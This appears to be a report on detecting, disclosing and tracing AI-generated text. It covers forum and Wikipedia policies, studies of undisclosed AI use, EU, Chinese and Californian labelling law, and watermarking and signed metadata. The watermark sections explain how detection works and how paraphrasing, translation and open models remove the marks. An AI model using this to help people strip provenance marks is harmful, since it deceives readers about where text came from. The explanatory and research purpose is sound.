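Wikipedia's volunteers give AI detectors a limited role. Under the English edition's guideline, style alone isn't enough evidence to sanction an editor, because some people write like LLMs. 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that even a very high detector score is no ground for speedy deletion, which removes a page without the usual discussion. Members of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, look for suspicious passages, compare the citations with the text, and check what else the same account has added.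 They use a tool called WikiBlame to find out who inserted a sentence. Since September 2026, the editing software has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata.

Hacker News relied on custom rather than a written rule against generated comments until March 2026. A moderator who posts as dang wrote in 2025 that the site had never allowed them, even long before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to add this to the written guidelines, partly because they arguably implied it already and members were coping well. In December 2025, *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* asked members about comments that openly quote a chatbot. A post by usefulposter about the March rule, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments a day later.

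The companies that run such sites may want something else. Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. According to Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated*, the network's default rule became in February 2024 that people must reference AI-generated content, while 25 listed sites, from Mathematics to Pets, banned it. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that the company has since tested an assistant that drafts answers with AI, which it hopes will reduce unanswered questions.

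### Which rules lead back to a source?

A label can show that AI was involved without giving readers a way to trace the text's facts to their source. The table compares what readers get under five of the rules.

| Rule | What a reader gets | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| EA Forum labels, 2026 | A rough estimate of how much of the wording is AI-written | Decide whether to read the post |
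| LessWrong blocks, 2026 | The AI passages, usually with the model's name | Separate the model's words from the author's |
| LessWrong quotations, 2025 | The model and how the author prompted it | Judge whether the claim was already in the prompt |
| web-platform-tests | A responsible person, and sometimes a note on how they used an LLM | Ask that person |
| Wikipedia | Citations and a dated edit history | Open the source, and find out who added the claim and when |

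The EA Forum's label reveals little about whether a post's facts were checked, as an example from its moderators shows. Two members use an LLM to find statistics on laws about gestation crates, the narrow cages in which farmers keep pregnant pigs. One checks the sources and the other doesn't. The moderators recommend the first practice and discourage the second, but if both members write their own sentences, neither post gets a label.

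LessWrong's definition has the same gap, since facts that an author found through an LLM don't count as LLM output. One member wrote that they cared far more about the source of the facts than about who chose the words, and wanted authors to flag facts that an LLM had supplied and nobody had verified. Another replied that this was ordinary careless research, like relying on a bad web page. The error is the same in both cases, but an author who relied on a web page can usually identify the page.

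The issue came up on LessWrong after moderators featured a post about solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. Jeffrey Heninger, a member who had shown the post to an expert, reported that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. One moderator, who had at first defended featuring it, accepted that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted. He still thought its central claim was sound and that the complaints about LLM research missed the point. The site's current policy would not have warned readers about the physics, because it wouldn't have required a label for the research.

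The 2026 policy also made claims harder to trace by asking for less metadata. The 2025 quotation rule required authors to describe the prompt, while the header of a block now gives only the model. The moderators say they are considering an option to show the prompt and how much a person edited the output. Stop Sloppypasta already suggests sharing the prompt and telling recipients what the sender has checked.

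Wikipedia's older rules on sourcing help most, because they apply no matter who or what wrote the sentence. Editors must cite sources for quotations and for any statement someone is likely to challenge. They also shouldn't cite works created by LLMs, unless a reliable outlet published them and evidently checked them for accuracy. This helps keep one AI-generated answer from becoming a source for the next.

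Readers still need to open the works a text cites to check them. Volunteers found AI-written passages in the article on the beetle species *Estola albosignata* that cited German and French works. The works existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. The volunteers could discover this because the article named the works.

Naming the chatbot, as Stanley requested, tells a reader which tool wrote the text but not where its facts came from. Stack Overflow warns on its help page that AI text may misrepresent the sources of knowledge behind it even when the person posting it credits the tool. It asks people who answer questions outside their expertise to find trustworthy sources themselves and reference them clearly.

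## Do people disclose AI text, and does the law make them?

Most publishers, unlike the forums with detectors, rely on writers to declare their own AI use. Researchers who have looked for such declarations in newspapers and journals have found very few. European law has required some declarations since August 2026.

### How often writers declare it

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 9.1% as AI-generated or mixed. The team, which included Pangram staff, then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven mentioned AI use.

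False positives can't explain this, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, about 170 (1%) of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be human writing. How much the writers used AI is less certain. The detector rated 43% of the flagged articles as mixed, and the team couldn't tell whether a model had drafted passages in those articles or only polished them.

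The team also reports that 94% of publishers didn't disclose AI use, but this figure is based on the newspapers' policies. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under published rules, and two banned it, although the detector had flagged an article in each.

Readers of these articles lacked information that bears on accuracy. The researchers checked 100 articles that the detector rated AI-generated and found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of them. Of 100 articles rated human-written, 5 contained such a claim.

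Academic journals have clearer rules than newspapers, but their authors seem to declare AI use even less often. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no policy the researchers could identify. He and Bu then searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 for a statement that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found one in 76 papers, or about 0.1%.

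Few papers disclose AI use, but the share is growing. In early 2023, 0.01% of papers declared it, and two years later 0.43% did. He and Bu estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that declared it, which means about 17% of papers showed such signs.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough. The method estimates AI use across a large group of papers but can't identify which ones used it, and it can't separate language polishing from generated text. He and Bu also counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections. In their survey of policies, many journals ask for the statement elsewhere, most often just before the references, and a few collect it through the submission system, where readers never see it. The true number of declarations is therefore probably higher than 76, though it would have to be many times higher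 to match the estimated number of papers that used AI.

AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu suggest that policies may still be encouraging some authors to declare it, but their data offer little support for this. Two-thirds of the papers with a declaration appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of all journals that had one (about 70%). If papers were spread evenly across journals, policies made no visible difference to how often authors declared AI use. However, He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample.

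### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know about the new policies, and that authors are unsure how much AI use they need to declare. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) supports the second point. Its survey of 65 computer science conferences found that 35 had disclosure policies, mostly modelled on those of four large professional societies. Two of the societies require authors to disclose any use of generative AI but give little guidance on when and where to do so, and none of the four specifies which details a statement should contain.

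Authors may also see no need to disclose AI use if they regard a chatbot as a better spellchecker. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, in which more than 90% considered it acceptable, at least under some conditions, to use AI for editing and translation.

Writers can't disclose AI text that they don't recognise. Russell and colleagues describe a newspaper article, apparently written by a person, containing a quotation that the detector marked as AI-generated. Somebody had probably sent the reporter a statement written by a chatbot. The reporter attributed the quotation to the right person, and neither the reporter nor the readers had any reason to suspect that a chatbot had written it.

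He and Bu think other authors may not disclose LLM use because they fear tougher reviews or damage to their reputation. In the discussion of the draft LLM policy for the Haskell compiler GHC, described in the previous section, one participant objected that truthful disclosure would lead to stricter review because reviewers distrust LLM code. Another replied that programmers had always been expected to declare code they copied from elsewhere, and that knowing its origin helps a reviewer. This participant added that the draft would also protect contributors, since reviewers could no longer reject a change just because an LLM wrote it, but conceded that some LLM code may need closer scrutiny. Disclosure could therefore lead to stricter review even if every reviewer acted fairly.

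### Does disclosure cost trust?

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments in which people judged somebody who had or hadn't disclosed using AI. In every experiment, disclosure reduced trust. According to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

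The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, because AI use seems to violate people's expectations about how someone should do a job. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people lost more trust in those whose AI use came out later than in those who disclosed it.

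This gives a self-interested writer a simple calculation. If disclosing costs an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs a larger amount *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, then silence costs *q* × *e* on average. Silence is the better bet whenever

*q* < *d* / *e*

If being exposed harmed a writer twice as much as disclosing AI use, the writer would be better off staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above one half. Few readers run a detector on what they read, so the chance is probably far lower for most writers.

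Experiments with news point the same way as those in grading, advertising and design. Toff and Simon (2025), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, showed Americans real AI-generated news articles, with and without an AI label. Readers considered the labelled news less trustworthy, although they didn't judge the articles less accurate or less fair. But this loss of trust largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources the model had used to write it.

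That exception suggests that readers react partly to not knowing a text's sources. A publisher who names the sources loses little by disclosing AI use, and also gives readers what they need to trace the claims.

Labels may not affect what readers believe, however. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The groups gave the messages similar accuracy ratings.

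The two results are compatible, because trusting a writer or publication is different from believing a claim. A reader can think less of a newspaper for using AI and still accept what the article says about student athletes. A label can therefore harm an honest publisher without making readers more careful about the facts.

### What readers infer from a missing label

If some texts carry a label, readers may take the others to be human-written or true. Psychologists first studied this side effect with fact-checkers' warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on only some false headlines. Participants rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked those headlines too. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* by Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020)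 didn't find this effect. In that experiment, tags such as "Rated false" left belief in untagged headlines unchanged.

AI labels have had a similar effect with images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, asked over 1,300 people in the United States and the EU to judge claims illustrated with pictures. When AI-generated pictures were labeled, people were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. Participants treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it only shows how the picture was made.

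In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, people judged messages much the same whether they were labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or unlabelled, which gives some reason to doubt that text labels work in the same way. But participants didn't see labelled and unlabelled messages together, and the side effect depends on that contrast.

Whatever readers infer, a missing label tells them almost nothing at present. Let *p* be the share of texts that contain AI writing and *d* the share of those whose authors disclose it. If nobody labels human writing as AI, the chance that an unlabelled text contains AI writing is

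*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

In the newspaper audit, 9.1% of articles contained AI text (*p*) and 3.5% of those disclosed it (*d*), so an unlabelled article had an 8.8% chance of containing AI text. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from a missing label. Graphite attributes about half of new web articles to AI. At the same disclosure rate, the chance for an unlabelled one would be 49%.

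If 90% of authors who used AI disclosed it, the chance that an unlabelled article in that group of web articles was AI-generated would fall to 9%. Readers could then rightly presume that an unlabelled article was human-written, and the 10% who didn't disclose their AI use would benefit from the others' compliance. Readers would still have no reason to think that the article was true.

### What European law requires of text

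The European Union's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2024, requires some disclosure. Article 50 puts one duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and another on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use them. Both have applied since 2 August 2026.

Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate so that software can recognise them as AI output, and must offer a way to detect them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before this duty began, and gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has expired.

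Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must mark summaries and paraphrases that go beyond minor polishing, but not spelling corrections or translations. They don't have to record where the content came from or how it changed. A mark therefore helps show that an AI system generated the words but may reveal nothing about their sources.

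The duty on deployers is the one readers could notice. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety, science and the economy. Its examples include a lifestyle website's article comparing diets for a disease and a listed company's report to investors. It excludes novels, and product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health. The disclosure has to be visible when a reader first sees the text, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough.

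The rule exempts publishers from labeling a text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, nor does a review by another AI system. The exemption lapses if somebody uses AI to rework the text after the review. The publisher should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

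Under the exemption, an AI-written article can appear without a label if an editor has checked it but must carry one if nobody has, the reverse of what many readers would expect. In effect, the label indicates missing review as well as AI authorship. This helps readers judge the facts only if publishers review as thoroughly as the Commission expects. Ars Technica had an editor-in-chief when it printed the AI-generated quotations described earlier, some months before the rule applied. Under the rule, an editor would have met the standard by comparing the quotations with Shambaugh's blog, but not by only reading the article for sense. Readers would probably have seen no label in either case.

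Many texts fall outside the rule altogether:

- **Private use.** Someone who uses a chatbot in a purely personal capacity isn't a deployer. The exclusion ends when a person regularly earns money from the activity.
- **Older text.** Publishers needn't label text that they published before 2 August 2026. They must label text that an AI generated earlier but that they publish later.
- **Text that others made.** A company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how it uses AI isn't a deployer. The same reasoning would probably apply to a website that buys articles from a freelancer who quietly uses a chatbot, so the duty would fall on the freelancer.

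The rules cover publishers outside Europe if they direct their text to readers in the EU. A fine for breaking either rule can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The official page, last updated in November, now describes them as adopted (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026).

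Enforcement has barely begun. According to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day the grace period ended, Poland opened the EU's first national AI enforcement office on 28 October 2026, and officials were still drafting common technical standards for marking AI content. Anyone may complain to such an authority about an unlabelled article, but they must first suspect that an AI wrote it.

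### The code of practice

A voluntary code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Six independent experts drafted it with over 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the code has since been formally judged adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

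CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* gives the total number of signatories. Those who signed the section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the code covers the chatbots behind much of the AI text that people post. The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* names six signatories to the section on labelling as examples, including Lufthansa, Lenovo, Bulgari and Getty Images. None of the six is a newspaper, though newspapers may have less need for the code, since they can rely on their existing editorial standards to claim the exemption.

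The Commission calls its AI icon optional, while Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* describes the code as obliging deployers to use the icon or an equivalent. Both descriptions can be right if signatories must use a clear label but may choose a design other than the icon. The icon doesn't identify the model, the prompt or the sources.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters and the large providers settled on a minimum length for marking of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because marking shorter texts would harm their quality. Many forum replies and product reviews are shorter than that.

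### China and California

China has broader rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which four government bodies issued in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September 2025. They explicitly cover text. Companies that offer chatbots or AI writing tools must put a visible notice or symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text. When they produce a file, they must also record in its metadata that the content is AI-generated, along with the service provider and a reference number for the content.

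A company may give a user text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labeling it. The company must keep records of this for at least six months. An investigator with access to those records could in principle link a text to an account, but an ordinary reader can't see them.

The Chinese measures also require users who post AI text to declare it with the platform's labelling tool, and they prohibit anyone from maliciously removing or falsifying a label. Platforms must check a file's metadata and display one of three notices, depending on the evidence that the content is AI-generated. The notice describes the content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and suspected AI-generated if the platform itself detects signs of AI.

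California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in this content and to offer a free tool for detecting them. A later law moved the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

### A reposted article under the three laws

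Suppose a company selling air purifiers has a chatbot write an article about microplastics and health, and publishes it without a label or sources. Another website copies the article word for word. The table shows what each law requires of the people and companies involved.

| | EU, Article 50 | China's measures | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the chatbot | Mark the text for software and offer a means of detection | Add a visible notice, and a record in the metadata of files | Nothing for text |
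| Company that first publishes it | Label it, unless somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility | Declare it when posting it on a platform | Nothing |
| Website that copies it | Nothing, unless it reworks the text with AI | Declare it when posting it on a platform, and leave any label in place | Nothing |
| Platform that carries it | Nothing, though the Commission encourages it to keep labels | Look for marks and show a notice | Nothing for text |

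Under the European Commission's reading of EU law, a website that only copies an AI-written article doesn't have to label it, because the website has no authority over how the AI was used. If it has an LLM reword the article first, as many would to avoid a charge of copying, it becomes a deployer of AI itself and has to label or review the result.

China's disclosure duty applies to anyone who posts AI text, including someone who republishes an article from another website. But that person may not know that an AI wrote it, and copying the text out of a file leaves behind the metadata that would have shown this. That leaves only the platform's own detection, which has the same error rates on edited text as other detectors.

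None of the three laws requires anyone to say where the article's figures came from. If the air purifier company had complied with Article 50, readers would have found either a notice that an AI had generated the text or just the contact details of a person responsible for it. The contact details would be more useful for tracing the claim, because a reader could ask that person which study the figure came from.

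## Can a text carry a record of its own origin?

European law now requires AI companies to put a mark into the text their systems generate. The mark is in the words themselves, so it could reveal AI text even where nobody has disclosed it. People and software can also record a text's origin in other ways when it is written. A file can carry signed metadata, which is information about its origin protected by a cryptographic signature. A publisher can declare a page's origin in the page's code. A chatbot company can sign the transcript of a conversation, and a search tool can control how a model cites the passages it has read.

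| Record | Who has to take part | What it can record | If someone copies only the words | If an LLM rewrites them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The company running the model, which also has to let people check | That its model probably chose some of the words | Survives in long passages | Mostly lost |
| Signed metadata | Whoever makes the file | The tool or the publisher, and anything else the signer enters | Lost | Lost |
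| Page-level declaration | The publisher | Author, sources and checking, as the publisher states them | Lost | Lost |
| Signed transcript | The model's provider, and the user who shares it | Model, prompt and exact output | Still usable if the user supplies the transcript | No longer matches the words |
| Identifier-based citation | The maker of the search tool | Sources | Survives if the references are copied too | Depends on whether the model keeps the references |

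### How a watermark gets into the words

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes an early method. The software seeds a random number generator with the preceding tokens and uses it to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small amount to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often. The split changes from one position to the next, so the model doesn't keep favouring the same words.

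Anyone who knows the rule for the split can look for the pattern. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the checker doesn't need the model, only the text. The checker works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens *g* among all *T* tokens, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is 0.5 and a text has 130 green tokens out of 200, chance would give about 100, and *z* is 4.2. Unmarked text exceeds a *z* of 4 only about three times in 100,000. Because *z* also depends on length, a text of 50 tokens with the same 65% of green tokens would score only 2.1, while one of 800 would score 8.5.

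If an editor replaces half of the 200 tokens with unmarked ones, the remaining 100 contain about 65 green tokens and the new 100 contain about 50 by chance. The expected *z* then falls to about 2.1. About one human-written text in 60 scores that high.

Even this figure holds only if the new words form a block, such as a rewritten second half. If they are scattered, each one also changes the seed for the tokens after it. When the split depends on one preceding token, only a quarter of the tokens keep both their original wording and their original seed, and *z* falls to about 1.1. When it depends on four, almost none do.

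SynthID-Text, the method that Google uses, leaves the model's scores alone and changes only how the software makes the random choice. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a tournament. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to give every possible next token a random value of 0 or 1. It draws two candidates according to the model's normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, choosing at random if they tie. In the full version, many candidates compete in successive rounds, each with new values. The team generally used 30 rounds. To check a text, the software recalculates the values and averages them:

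score = (sum of the values of every token in every round) / (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to come next, and the software draws two candidates for a single round. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, the software chooses "overcast" unless both candidates are "grey", so "overcast" appears 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the key may give "grey" the 1 instead. On average each word still appears half the time, so the method need not make the writing worse. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on nearly 20 million live answers from Google's Gemini and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

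The pattern can exist only where the model has more than one plausible next word. In another of Anthropic's examples, only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If the model gives that word a probability of 99%, both candidates will be "Mathematica" 98% of the time, and the key will then have no effect on the choice. Names, dates and figures usually leave little choice, so the mark is weakest in the sentences readers are most likely to want to trace. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models, which also weakens the mark.

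### Which chatbots mark their text, and who can check

Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini when Dathathri and colleagues published their paper in October 2024. It has been less clear about whether it also marks text from the Gemini API, through which other companies use its models. When a game developer asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone answering for Google first said no, then checked with the team and said yes. The developer could not test either answer because Google offers no public tool for checking text. On 6 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in, but Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it accepts only images, video and audio.

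Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text and that it would add the mark to older models over the following months. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. In October, OpenAI chose a narrower plan to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and to let developers elsewhere switch the mark on for their own products (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). An article that someone in Ohio generated with ChatGPT may therefore contain no mark.

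Readers can't use any of the three to check a text themselves. Anthropic promised a detection service for developers, and OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The EU's code of practice asks providers to offer detection, but it reserves less reliable checks, including watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists, according to the law firm PLMJ. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers among those entitled to free access without volume limits.

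Companies also have a technical reason to keep the key secret. Anyone who has it can produce marked text, so publishing it would let a forger make human writing look like the model's work. Google's *SynthID*, a guide for developers, warns that others could "trivially" copy a watermark whose settings leak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions* also lists imitation as a weakness of text watermarks. Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but everyone else then has to trust the company's answer about whether a text is marked.

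Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out ChatGPT or Gemini. The code requires providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service. That will save time, but it won't remove the errors. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, 9.6% of human texts will get at least one false flag.

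A positive result shows that the company's model probably chose some of the words. Anthropic says that it can't separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that the mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the company's warning that text Claude had only proofread might trigger the mark. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) criticised this because the law doesn't require a mark on proofread text. The next day Anthropic explained that a proofreading model mostly repeats the writer's own words, so little or none of the text can carry the mark. But Claude chooses every word of a translation. If a doctor writes a leaflet in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text will be marked, although every fact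 in it came from the doctor.

Someone who downloads an open model can avoid the watermark. Google's open version of SynthID-Text is an optional step that a programmer adds when running a model, and without it the text is unmarked.

### What editing does to a watermark

A watermark survives copying and pasting because the pattern is in the words. Google's guide says that SynthID-Text also survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

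According to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text wrongly. After a quarter of the words have changed, it catches 17%. The steep drop makes sense if each changed word also disturbs the seeds of its neighbours, as in the green-list example.

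These rates determine how strongly a missing mark suggests that a person wrote a text. Suppose a marked version of ChatGPT wrote half of a set of passages and people wrote the rest. If nobody has edited the passages, one without a detectable mark has a 17% chance of being ChatGPT's. If someone has changed a quarter of the words in each passage, the chance is 46%, close to the 50% a reader would assume without the test.

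Deliberate paraphrasing does more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. Paraphrasing software removed the mark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts that the detector had recognised, and from every text marked with two other schemes, including the green-list method.

The SynthID results come from an open-source configuration, not Google's own system. That configuration recognised only 20% of marked texts before paraphrasing, usually returned "uncertain", and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. Google's detector may do much better on unedited text. But the researchers also cite a separate test in which SynthID detection fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation, so the weakness isn't limited to their configuration.

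*VOW* (2026), which presents a watermark that outsiders can verify, reports a similar result. After GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased marked texts, the paper's method detected fewer than 10% of them, and none of the other methods tested was reliable either.

Some researchers try to attach the pattern to the text's meaning, which paraphrasing should preserve. *PASA* (2026) bases the random choices on the text's region of meaning rather than on the exact preceding tokens. After a model had replaced some of the tokens, the detector still gave a randomly chosen marked text a higher score than an unmarked one about 94% of the time. The method also withstood paraphrasing better than token-based methods. These results are encouraging, but a usable detector must also rarely flag human writing, which is a harder test. No company is known to use the method in a chatbot.

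Ordinary website owners have little reason to attack a watermark, but they may remove it by accident. For example, someone might take an answer from Claude, have another company's model make it friendlier, and then cut it to fit a page. Those edits include most of the steps the researchers used in their attacks.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata can hold far more detail than a watermark. To sign a file, software computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anything in the file changes. It then writes a record containing the hash and facts such as the time and the tool used, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can be given the matching public key to check the signature because, unlike a watermark's key, it can't be used for forgery.

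The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Camera makers and photo editing programs already use it to record where a picture came from. Anthropic attaches a C2PA record to files that Claude produces in supported formats, such as PNG and JPG images. The record shows that Claude made or processed the file and doesn't identify the user. Anthropic says that some platforms and features may not support every kind of mark.

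Text in a chat window or on a web page has no file around it to hold a record of its origin. According to Freshfields, the EU's code normally requires two layers of marking where no single technique is good enough, but it requires only a watermark for free-form text because such text can't carry metadata.

Engineers can try to hide information in text by inserting Unicode characters that most programs don't display. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the older ways of marking text and note that it can leave noticeable traces. The mark would survive an ordinary copy and paste but disappear if someone retyped the words or a website removed unusual characters.

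If an accountancy firm publishes a tax guide as a signed file, anyone with the file can confirm that the firm signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If a blogger copies three paragraphs into a post, the signature isn't copied with them, so the blog's readers have no sign that a signed original exists. A reader who finds the original can still compare the two. Any edit to the signed file makes the check fail, whether it corrects one comma or changes every tax rate.

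Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and suggest that people instead prove cryptographically that their writing is human. A signature alone can't prove this, because the owner of a key can sign any text, including an answer pasted from ChatGPT. The signature can prove who vouched for the text. This is less than Dolezal and colleagues hope for, but it would help somebody trace a claim by identifying a person or organisation to ask.

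The signer decides whether a record also names the sources. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that the EU's code encourages companies to consider standards that give further information about a work's origin as it passes from one program to the next. IPTC takes this to mean C2PA and a related standard for information about creators. Because the code only encourages this, a file whose record shows only that an AI made it can still comply.

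### Declarations in web pages

A publisher could declare AI use in a web page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, or in an HTTP header, a line of information that the server sends along with the page. Search engines and browsers could read either one. The label would be very easy to add, but just as easy to leave out or falsify.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose a much fuller record. They designed a format called Agent Text Markup Language (ATML), which a publisher would offer to AI agents alongside the ordinary page. It has fields for who wrote the text (a person, an agent or both), who commissioned it, and which sources it came from, with their addresses and the dates on which the writer retrieved them. Another field gives the level of human supervision:

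- **Level 0:** an AI wrote the text and nobody reviewed it.
- **Level 1:** an AI wrote it, and a person reviewed and edited it and is responsible for its accuracy.
- **Level 2:** a person wrote it with help from AI.
- **Level 3:** a person wrote it without AI.

They argue that HTML has no standard way to express this. That is slightly overstated, since HTML has long had a tag for a page's author and an attribute for a quotation's source. Neither covers AI use or checking, though.

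The publisher would sign the declaration and a hash of the text, using an extension of C2PA. Each listed source would have its own signed record where possible, so a program could trace a claim back from page to page. If it found only AI-written pages, it could give the claim less weight. This would address the loop in which AI search engines learn from pages that other AI systems wrote.

Bandara and colleagues accept that a publisher can still lie, but point out that a signed lie can be attributed to somebody. If a publisher repeatedly made false declarations, the authorities that vouch for its key could revoke the key, and readers' software would stop trusting all of its pages. This works only if somebody finds the lies and the publisher can't easily obtain another key. A company that makes hundreds of cheap websites would lose little if one of them became distrusted, and it could also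 publish without ATML.

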